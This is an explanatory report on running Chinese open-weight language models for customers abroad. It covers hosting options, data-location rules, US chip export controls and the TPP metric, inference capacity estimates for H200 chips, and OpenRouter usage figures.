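# Chinese cloud companies, Chinese open AI models abroad, and US chip export controls

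## What does it take to run a Chinese open model for users abroad?

Chinese companies publish many of the AI language models they train. Anyone may download the files for free, adapt them and run them, and companies in many countries do. But running a large model takes specialised AI chips, and the US government restricts what the American firms that design the leading chips, chiefly Nvidia, may sell to Chinese buyers. A Chinese cloud company that cannot get enough chips to run the published models for customers in Jakarta or Frankfurt has to leave those customers to other providers.

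Suppose an Indonesian retailer wants an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about deliveries and refunds, and wants to build it on a Chinese model.

### From the download to the bill

The retailer first picks a model. A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the text it produces for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights others are free to download, use and modify. Few developers also release their training data and code, and many people reserve the term "open source" for models released with both.

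An operator might choose V4.1-Flash, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in September 2026. Its MIT licence lets anyone download, modify and run it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Some licences carry conditions. For example, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, requires very large commercial users of its Kimi K2 to credit the model.

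The retailer cannot download every Chinese model. In November, Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reported that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. A few weeks later Alibaba released a much smaller model that customers can run on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). DeepSeek announced on 3 December that it will decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to release the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). A foreign customer who wants a closed model has to buy it as a service from the developer or a partner. If more of the strongest Chinese models are closed, the chips available to the developer will matter more.

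The next step is tailoring, which means adapting a published model to a language, a trade or a customer. The weights of V4.1-Flash contain nothing about this retailer's refund rules. The retailer can fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on, say, several thousand past conversations in Indonesian. It can also use retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. The retailer keeps its rules in a database, and a search program finds the passages relevant to each question and adds them to the model's prompt. Retrieval is usually the easier start for customer service, because refund rules change and editing a document costs less than another round of training. Chinese clouds sell tools for both methods, and Forrester, a market-research firm, describes the ones Alibaba Cloud offers.

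The weights then have to be loaded into the memory of AI chips. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which take up 552 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves about 88 for the cache, the temporary data a model stores for each active conversation. The smaller Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, would fit on one H100.

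When a shopper writes in, software splits the message into tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. The chips process the input tokens and then generate the reply one token at a time, running the model again for each one. V4.1-Flash activates only some of its parameters, 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so an output token takes about 32 billion operations.

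Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. It comes after training, the stage that sets the model's weights. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text in its main training run, and the chips were then free for other work. Inference needs chips for as long as the assistant is in service, because every question requires a new computation.

The amount of computation needed depends on traffic. If the retailer has 100,000 conversations a month, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the total is less than two hours' work for one H100 at its theoretical top speed, though real speeds are far lower. But eight chips have to hold the weights all month, however few shoppers write in, so a small customer with its own server pays mostly for idle hardware. A company that serves thousands of customers from the same chips can spread that cost, which is the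 economic case for buying the model as a service.

Such services usually charge by the token. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). The retailer's 300 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens would cost $75 a month, or less if much of the input repeats, because DeepSeek charges only $0.003 per million tokens for input already in its cache.

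DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours. In early September, its *Models & Pricing* listed those hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is the working day in Beijing and in Jakarta, where clocks are an hour behind. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) likens the scheme to electricity markets. The comparison fits because a host cannot store unused computing capacity for busier hours.

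### Four ways to run the assistant

A model's host is whoever runs it, on their own or rented chips, and answers users' requests. The host doesn't have to be the developer, and the retailer can choose from four kinds of host.

| Way of running the model | Who owns the chips | Who can see the data | Who earns the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own servers | The retailer | The retailer | Sellers of chips and servers |
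| A non-Chinese cloud | The cloud company, or an operator that leases to it | The retailer and the cloud company | The cloud company |
| A Chinese cloud's data centre abroad | The Chinese provider, or an operator that leases to it | The retailer and the Chinese provider | The Chinese provider, sometimes also the developer |
| The developer's service, run from China | The developer, or a company that leases to it | The retailer and the developer | The developer |

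If the retailer runs the model on its own servers, shoppers' messages stay on site. It owes DeepSeek no fee because the MIT licence doesn't require one. But it has to pay for hardware even when the hardware sits idle, and for engineers who can keep it running at any hour.

The retailer can avoid both by using a non-Chinese cloud. NVIDIA offers DeepSeek's V4 Pro as a trial service under its own terms, with a notice that a third party built the model. DeepSeek's data practices do not apply when someone else runs the weights, and VentureBeat points out that the data does not go to China if the model runs locally or on chips in the United States. Hosts also set their own prices, so a developer that publishes its weights has to compete with them. In early September, DeepSeek's off-peak prices for the July release of V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, were $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output.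 Doubleword, a company that specialises in inference, listed the same weights at $0.09 and $0.18, but warned that it had limited capacity for immediate answers.

A Chinese provider is a company that sells computing capacity or hosted models and has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever its data centres are. Alibaba Cloud, the largest in China, sells models through its Model Studio platform. The retailer would rent no machines and pay only when it calls a model. It could choose Alibaba's own Qwen models or Alibaba Cloud's hosted versions of DeepSeek and Kimi.

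On Alibaba Cloud, two settings determine where a customer's data goes. The company's customer guide, *Regions and service deployment scopes*, explains that the "region" sets where requests and answers are stored, while the "deployment scope" sets where they are processed. The regions include Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. A customer using the Frankfurt region can keep processing within the EU or choose the global scope, which draws on a larger pool of chips but may send text stored in Germany through machines elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud promises never to train models on customers' data and encrypts the data in transit. The encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but the host's machines ordinarily have to decrypt it to compute an answer.

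According to the same guide, Model Studio offered fine-tuning only in its Beijing region at the end of November 2026. The retailer could use Qwen from Singapore and add retrieval in its own software. To train the model further, it would have to either send its past conversations to Beijing for Model Studio to use or rent chips and do the training itself.

Last, the retailer could buy from DeepSeek directly through its API, the interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's model. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China, uses what they type to train its models, and may share data with public authorities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Chinese company controls the data from the moment of collection, with no European subsidiary in between. The policy does not cover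 the shoppers, who deal with the retailer's assistant and not with DeepSeek. Under the platform's terms of service (DeepSeek, 2025), the retailer must tell shoppers what happens to their data and have a legal basis for passing it on. The retailer owns the model's answers but may have to pay in advance, and it must bring any lawsuit in a Chinese court under Chinese law.

### The companies

Four Chinese providers matter most for foreign customers:

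- Alibaba Cloud belongs to the e-commerce group Alibaba. It has had its international headquarters in Singapore since 2015, and Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced further data centres in Malaysia and the Philippines.
- Huawei Cloud is part of Huawei, the telecoms-equipment maker, which also designs AI chips. It has marketed DeepSeek's models to customers in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.
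- Tencent Cloud is the cloud business of Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat and an investor in several of the developers below.
- Volcano Engine, which trades abroad as BytePlus, is the cloud arm of ByteDance, the company that created TikTok.

Among the developers, four names recur:

- The Qwen team works inside Alibaba and publishes models in many sizes, from ones that fit on a phone upwards.
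- DeepSeek was the project of Liang Wenfeng, who founded it in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*.
- Moonshot AI is the start-up behind the Kimi models, which are strongest at writing code and using software tools.
- Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.

Only Alibaba is a leading name in both lists, which affects who profits from an open release. When a foreign company adopts Qwen, Alibaba can hope to sell it cloud services too. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Z.ai had no cloud or large-scale computing infrastructure of their own at the end of 2025 and seemed to rely on partners to reach customers. They were also unsure whether any of these strategies would be lucrative. DeepSeek has since begun to seek other hosts openly. With V4.1-Flash,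 it invited anyone planning a deployment of 2,000 AI chips to get in touch.

### Export controls and the measure of a chip

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. American controls still apply after the first sale, so a company in Malaysia needs Washington's permission to ship a controlled Nvidia chip on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell some Nvidia chips to China under certain conditions, and that November it put limits on Chinese companies renting chips in other countries.

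BIS mainly uses total processing performance (TPP) to measure computing power when deciding which chips to control. TPP is twice the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved (National Law Review, 2026). A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition, which inference repeats for each active parameter. The formula doubles the number of steps because each one counts as two operations.

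For the H100, Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, supplies the ingredients. The chip has 528 units for this kind of arithmetic. Each performs 512 multiply-accumulate steps per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the H100 works twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives 15,832. The formula includes the bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers.

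TPP doesn't count memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ considerably in how many shoppers they serve.

BIS scores a whole data centre by adding up the scores of its chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s just exceed. A deployment of 2,000 chips, the size DeepSeek has in mind, would total nearly 32 million TPP if the chips were H100s.

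The Indonesian retailer can run its assistant on a Chinese model it downloaded for free, without any Chinese company's help. Alibaba Cloud and its Chinese competitors would like the retailer to run the model on their clouds instead, but they need chips to offer that. If the United States let them buy or rent more American chips, would they win much more of this business abroad?

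## Why would more AI chips help Chinese providers sell abroad?

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that executives at leading American AI companies worried most about the effect in other countries, where they expected Chinese companies to build data centres with the chips and undercut American providers. The Daily Upside quotes Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP) predicting much the same, that Chinese clouds would run Chinese models on Nvidia chips and compete with American companies abroad. Albergotti reports that White House officials disagreed, partly because they thought too few H200s would go to China to matter.

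The argument has six premises:

1. Answering users' requests takes AI chips.
2. Chinese providers have fewer chips than they need.
3. More American chips would give them more capacity than customers in China use up.
4. They would offer some of that capacity abroad.
5. Foreign users of Chinese models would buy it, although they could run the same models elsewhere.
6. The revenue would pay for still more capacity.

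Inference takes chips, and there is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of them. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company could not install servers as fast as demand grew, and that even its three-to-five-year-old chips were running at full capacity, according to ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа*. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more. When the remote-access rule came out in November 2026, Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its data centre plans around the world, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That warning is directly relevant to sales abroad because it comes from a seller and concerns foreign capacity.

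Capital is also in short supply, and permission to buy more chips does little for a start-up that can't afford them. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital were both to blame for the shortage of compute at Chinese AI companies. He compared the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

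### Three routes to a customer abroad

More American chips could help a Chinese provider serve the Indonesian retailer in three ways, and US law treats them very differently.

The provider could use American chips in a data centre outside China, either its own or a local operator's. The American executives had this route in mind, and the US government has done more to close it than any other. McGuire points out in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that BIS's January 2026 chip rule kept a "presumption of denial" for chips bound for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, which means BIS will normally refuse a licence. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign operators without a licence until 19 November 2026, when the remote-access rule began to require one above a set amount of compute.

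Renting chips abroad had become a large source of compute for Chinese companies. CNA cites an October 2026 IFP study estimating that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Not all of that capacity would serve foreign customers, because Chinese companies also used rented chips to train their own models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule would probably affect the training timelines of the company's next models.

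The provider could instead keep the chips in China and answer foreign requests over the network. In *"Experts" wrong again*, the blogger kdwalmsley describes this as a new industry called "token outbound". He claims that start-ups across Asia buy from it because their own countries have too few data centres, but he offers little sales data. Still, the approach is technically possible, and DeepSeek's own service already works this way.

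Network delay is a weak obstacle to serving foreign customers from China. A signal takes 32.7 milliseconds to make the round trip between Shantou, on China's southern coast, and Singapore, according to kdwalmsley. DeepSeek's system produced 20 to 22 tokens a second in early 2025, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, so a 500-token answer took about 24 seconds. The trip to Singapore would add about a thousandth to that. Distance matters more for an AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, but even a hundred calls in a row would add only about three seconds. A round trip between Beijing and Frankfurt would take nearly 80 milliseconds through a straight glass fibre, and longer through real cables, which take detours. Even so, someone waiting for a typed answer would hardly notice. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology,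 also doubts that delay would rule out remote inference for most uses.

Rules on where data may go are a bigger obstacle. EU law, for example, restricts transfers of personal data to countries, including China, whose protections the European Commission has not found adequate. A German company may therefore need a host that processes its customers' messages inside the EU, and more H200s in Guangdong would not meet that need. The network route works much better for a company that wants a model to translate product descriptions, because such a company may have no personal data to send.

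McGuire, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, expects a third route. American chips such as the H200 would do work in data centres in China that Chinese-made chips would otherwise have done. Chinese companies could then use the Chinese-made chips to add capacity abroad, in places such as Kuala Lumpur, where they have little chance of getting a licence for American ones.

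McGuire also thinks the policy on data centres abroad ensures that Chinese companies won't use American chips to compete with American clouds globally. This overstates the policy's effect, because a Chinese company with a data centre in Guangdong can serve customers in Singapore over the network.

Selling American chips to China would free up Chinese chips for use abroad only if buyers in China then wanted fewer Chinese chips, which Beijing is trying to prevent. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) predicts that Beijing will keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing requirements and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. If those policies work, Huawei's chips will have buyers at home no matter how many H200s arrive. Any Chinese chips that were freed up would also have to be able to support a service abroad.

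### How much compute would H200 sales add?

IFP estimated how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 the United States and China would each obtain. The estimates depend partly on how many bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. The previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, goes down only to 8 bits. American companies have far more Blackwells, so their lead looks larger if one assumes that they use 4-bit arithmetic widely.

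| Case | US lead with 8-bit arithmetic | US lead with 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No exports to China and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| H200 exports without a quantity limit | 4.0 to 1.3 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

The study's summary gives a range of 1.2 to 6.7 times for unrestricted exports. The low end is slightly below that in the detailed results. IFP thought the true figure might lie between the 8-bit and 4-bit figures, because companies were only beginning to use 4-bit arithmetic.

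The second row covers several scenarios for Chinese demand and the supply of chips. IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on a Blackwell chip, but get only 70 percent as much compute. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies and for some smuggled Blackwells. In some scenarios, production for China took manufacturing capacity away from chips for American customers.

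If that last effect were zero, a fall in the 8-bit lead from 21 to 4.0 would mean that China obtained about five times as much new compute as it would have without exports, and a fall to 1.3 would mean about 16 times as much. But these multiples cover all uses of compute, including training, research and inference for customers in China.

McGuire based his estimate on the legal limit rather than Chinese demand. The January rule caps exports of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Analysts put American purchases of the H200 at about 2 million, so the cap would be about 1 million. He calculated that 1 million H200s would add 250 percent to the compute installed in China in 2026, compared with using only Chinese chips. A million H100s, which the rule might also allow, would double that increase.

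An increase of 250 percent means three and a half times the original amount, and it implies that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s in 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) similarly estimated that the cap would allow almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the expected Chinese output. But McGuire's baseline leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad, and including them would make the percentage increase smaller.

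Deliveries have fallen well short of the cap. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* mentions a reported limit of 75,000 chips each, which would total 750,000. By November 2026, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Another 600,000 or so sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason.

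By McGuire's method, the chips in Hong Kong alone would add 150 percent to a year's domestic supply. If they are still there, Beijing could let them into the mainland without any new shipment from Nvidia, so China's import policy matters as much to the argument as US export policy. MERICS, a German research institute on China, thinks Beijing is weighing the growth of its AI industry against self-reliance, and finds signs that its push for domestic chips can't keep pace with demand for compute.

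### What could 10,000 chips serve?

Ten thousand H200s is roughly what each of those internet companies received. How many people could they serve?

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its inference system in early 2025, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces. Over 24 hours, the system took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. Each server had eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with slower links between chips. A server averaged 73,700 tokens a second when processing input or 14,800 when producing output.

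At those speeds, the day's traffic would need about 96 servers for input and 131 for output, or about 1,815 chips. That is consistent with DeepSeek's estimate of the daily cost, $87,072, which works out to 1,814 chips at its assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

Now take the Indonesian retailer's typical conversation, with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At DeepSeek's speeds it uses this much server time:

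3,000 ÷ 73,700 + 500 ÷ 14,800 ≈ 0.0745 seconds

Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

1,250 × 86,400 ÷ 0.0745 ≈ 1.45 billion conversations a day

That comes to about 5 trillion tokens a day. No service runs at full load around the clock, but if the servers are busy half the time, they would handle about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 725 million conversations. If each user has ten such conversations a day, 10,000 chips could serve about 70 million people.

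Independent tests give similar speeds for this kind of model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s with open-source software. Each eight-chip server took in 52,300 tokens a second and produced 22,300. At full load, those speeds would give 1.35 billion conversations a day, 7 percent fewer than DeepSeek's own figures give. vLLM (2025), an open-source inference software project, reported 2,200 output tokens a second per chip on the H200, or 17,600 for an eight-chip server. That is between DeepSeek's result and LMSYS's.

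The choice of model changes the answer much more. DeepSeek's figures are for V3 and R1, and R1 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. V4.1-Flash activates less than half as many, so the same chips should serve more people with it. The larger V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports its speed on the B200, a Blackwell chip. With each user receiving 50 tokens a second, the figures work out at about 650 tokens a second per chip when the model came out and nearly 1,100 six weeks later, with the whole gain coming from software. vLLM (2026) reached 25,000 tokens a second per chip with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, counting input and output together. The example comes to fewer than 6,000 by the same count, so the estimate of 70 million users could easily be several times too low or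 too high.

Users also differ greatly in how much server time they need. A programmer whose AI agent reads 5 million tokens of code in a day and writes 100,000 would use about 75 seconds of it, a thousand times as much as one of the retailer's conversations. With the servers busy half the time, the 10,000 chips could support about 720,000 such programmers, and probably fewer, because long inputs slow the chips down.

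The White House's claim that the volumes would be too low to matter looks weak for customer-service chat, since one company's 10,000 chips could serve a great many foreign retailers. The claim is easier to defend for coding agents.

H200s would not make Chinese providers the cheapest hosts, however. American clouds can buy Blackwells, which IFP estimated cost about the same per unit of work as H200s on many inference tasks but do up to five times as much work per dollar on the tasks that suit them. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running DeepSeek's R1 on the H100 and on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwells. When each user receives 54 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on the Blackwells. At a slightly slower speed, SemiAnalysis found that tokens cost more than four times as much on the H100 as on another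 Blackwell chip, the B300. The H200 performs better than the H100, up to twice as well according to Nvidia, but that wouldn't close a sevenfold gap.

A Chinese provider could still charge less if it accepted losses or received subsidies. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Albergotti that Chinese companies were willing to lose hundreds of billions of dollars to gain market share. There is a precedent in solar panels, where subsidised Chinese manufacturers drove American ones out of the market. But Albergotti notes that Nvidia's software ties AI developers to its chips, while established solar panel sellers had no comparable protection.

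### Would foreign customers get any of the capacity?

Chinese companies might use every additional chip for training or for customers at home. This is the hardest objection to answer, and some opponents of chip sales provide evidence for it. IFP describes Chinese clouds taking foreign business as a worst case that would arise if exports exceeded Chinese demand. McGuire expects American chips in China to go to training and other sensitive uses.

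Demand in China is far from satisfied. Jacob Cooke of WPIC, a consultancy in Beijing, told CNA that Chinese businesses still have a lot of "untapped demand" for Alibaba's AI services. When Alibaba rationed its servers in 2025, Wu said that customers who used all its cloud services would get priority over those who rented chips for simple inference, according to ServerNews. The policy didn't rank customers by nationality, but a foreign retailer that only wants answers from Qwen would get low priority under it.

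The objection is weaker than it seems, because a company can sell abroad before it has satisfied every customer at home. It only has to expect more profit or market share from the next foreign customer than from the next Chinese one. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba announces partnership with Nvidia despite Beijing’s bans* reports that in September 2025, two months before Wu described the rationing, Alibaba announced data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands and more in five other markets. More chips could therefore help Chinese providers sell abroad even without capacity beyond home demand, as long as some share of each new batch went to foreign customers.

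Buying new chips for training can also free older ones to run models for customers. This work, called inference, often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, and memory speeds have improved more slowly than calculating speeds. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that older chips therefore stay useful for inference long after they have become outdated for training. If Alibaba trains on new H200s, it can use its older chips to answer customers' requests.

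A provider with chips in China could also sell capacity that is idle in the evening to customers farther west. DeepSeek's peak hours end at 10:00 UTC, which is 18:00 in Beijing, 11:00 in Frankfurt in winter and 07:00 in São Paulo, so a Brazilian company's whole working day is off-peak. DeepSeek's lower off-peak price already encourages these customers to buy. A provider can sell this capacity only if it does not need the same chips for training overnight.

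Additional chips would therefore probably produce some foreign capacity, but much less than the national totals suggest.

### Which premises still need evidence?

Chinese companies' published revenue doesn't show how much computing capacity they would offer abroad. Alibaba's cloud and AI computing revenue from external customers rose 64 percent in the quarter to September 2026, and the company wants external cloud revenue of $100 billion by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026). But "external" means customers outside the Alibaba group, whether in China or abroad. IBTimes UK also relays a report that an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore prepaid about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Alibaba could use that capacity either to train its next Qwen model or to serve customers in the region.

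Figures on how providers divide their chips between training and inference, and where their inference customers are, would settle much of this. A rougher test would compare the companies that received about 10,000 H200s each with similar companies that received none. If the argument is right, the companies that received the chips should have expanded their foreign services or cut their foreign prices more than the others.

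Showing that more chips would increase sales abroad also requires evidence of demand. A foreign company that runs Qwen on its own servers uses a Chinese model but buys nothing from a Chinese cloud, so model downloads alone can't show that customers are waiting for Chinese cloud capacity.

Revenue from serving models may pay for less expansion than DeepSeek's 2025 figures suggest. Analytics Vidhya reports that if DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token on one day in 2025, it would have taken in $562,027, more than six times the $87,072 rent for the chips. But that total included traffic from DeepSeek's free website and app, and the rent didn't cover research or staff. Prices have also fallen. At V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates, the same tokens would bring in about $142,000. That is still more than the rent, and V4.1-Flash should need fewer chips, but it leaves much less to reinvest.

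Foreign revenue would matter most to developers with little capital, such as Moonshot. Alibaba can already spend heavily without it. Its capital expenditure reached 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to CNA. Lack of permission limits Alibaba's chip purchases more than lack of money does.

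## How widely are Chinese open models used abroad, and who runs them?

Chinese models processed more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter is an American service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. DeepSeek's own service handled only about a sixth of that week's OpenRouter traffic for DeepSeek's models, and other hosts handled the rest. Most of the companies that offer DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter are not Chinese.

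### Downloads and derived models

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website that counts each model's downloads. The count is a poor measure of use. If the Indonesian retailer's servers download the weights again whenever they restart, one customer can add hundreds of downloads. A hosting company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. And someone who tries a model for an afternoon counts as much as a bank that relies on it for years.

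Derived models are somewhat better evidence of use, because somebody had to work on each one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and attributes this partly to Qwen's permissive licence, which allows commercial use. Many of these models are experiments or compressed copies that few people ever run. The count also leaves out some of the most serious users, because a company that fine-tunes Qwen on its customers' records has good reason not to publish the result.

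There is less evidence about firms. Hugging Face relays a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm a16z, that a significant portion of American start-ups now build on Chinese open models. Casado mostly meets companies that want American venture capital, and they may be quicker to try a new model than a retailer in Jakarta. Measuring demand for Chinese compute would require asking a representative sample of firms which model they use and who runs it.

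Some governments build on Chinese weights too. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It has based versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in late 2025 it added one based on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes this mixing of American and Chinese bases as a deliberate hedge against depending on either country. AI Singapore publishes its models, and the Qwen version is small enough to run on one H100. A government programme can therefore adopt Chinese weights without buying computing power from a Chinese company.

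In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but Sharma reports that it retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

### Tokens, requests and sales

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, which is a much closer measure of actual use than download counts. Its traffic grew from 7.18 trillion tokens a week in November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later, and Yicai Global reports that six of the nine most-used models were Chinese by then. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analyses a year of the platform's data and dates the start of the lasting Chinese lead to about 19 March 2026. Free Chinese models made up only about 10 percent of the traffic, so free access doesn't explain the lead.

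Low prices probably explain much of the use of Chinese open models abroad. DeepSeek charges as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

The apparent size of the lead depends on the measure. For the week of 5 to 11 October, Dong-A Ilbo gives shares of requests, and Chinese state outlet Global Times gives token totals in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates what each host earns from its traffic on the platform.

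| Measure on OpenRouter | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests, 5–11 October | About 48% | 40.3% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) |
| Tokens, 5–11 October | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion |
| Estimated sales on 27 November | $83,900 (DeepSeek's own service) | $6.66 million (OpenAI's own service) |

The token totals seem to cover only the most popular models. In Yicai Global's figures for November, the Chinese and American totals add up to about 130 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens. The other 80 trillion presumably went to models outside the top nine, so dividing one national total by the other exaggerates the Chinese lead.

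AI agents account for much of the gap between requests and tokens. An agent that writes software sends the model its whole history at every step. If it has read 100,000 tokens of code and then takes 50 more steps, it sends over 5 million input tokens, although the code hasn't changed. The host caches its earlier calculations and charges very little for the repeated text. Vantage estimates that input made up 98.6 percent of the tokens that DeepSeek's newest Flash model processed on DeepSeek's service on 27 November, and that 98.6 percent of this input came from the cache.

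A few programs also produce a large part of the traffic. The biggest user of V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter is Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program that sends it more than twice as many tokens as the next program, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). A rise in the weekly total may therefore come from existing users running longer jobs rather than from more companies adopting the model.

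American companies have much higher sales. On 27 November, OpenAI earned about 80 times as much as DeepSeek from roughly a quarter as many tokens. Between 1 August and that day, the tokens on DeepSeek's service rose 19-fold, but Vantage's estimate of its sales rose only fivefold. Traffic of this kind would bring in little foreign revenue to pay for more capacity.

OpenRouter's users also probably care more about price than most companies do, because developers go there to compare models and switch between them. Yicai Global notes that the data leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. JDN points out that OpenAI didn't rank first in any month of the year JDN studied, probably because its customers buy from it directly. DeepSeek's direct customers are missing as well. The weekly rankings don't separate users by country, so some of the demand may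 come from China.

### Which companies run the models?

Vantage's daily figures for DeepSeek's own service add up to 12.7 trillion tokens for 16 to 22 November. OpenRouter counted 80.4 trillion tokens that week for DeepSeek's two most popular models. DeepSeek therefore ran about 16 percent of the traffic itself, and other hosts ran the rest. The split is rough, because Vantage's figures imply about 315 trillion tokens for the whole platform that week, about 50 percent more than OpenRouter reported.

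On 23 November, OpenRouter listed 29 hosts for V4.1-Flash. At least four were Chinese: Alibaba, Baidu, SiliconFlow and StreamLake. The others included Google, the chip-rental company CoreWeave, and specialist inference companies such as DeepInfra, Together and Fireworks. The largest host had 13.2 percent of the model's tokens on 1 December, according to a later copy of OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. That host's prices match DeepInfra's. DeepSeek was not on the November list because it had moved its own service to an updated version of the model, released in October.

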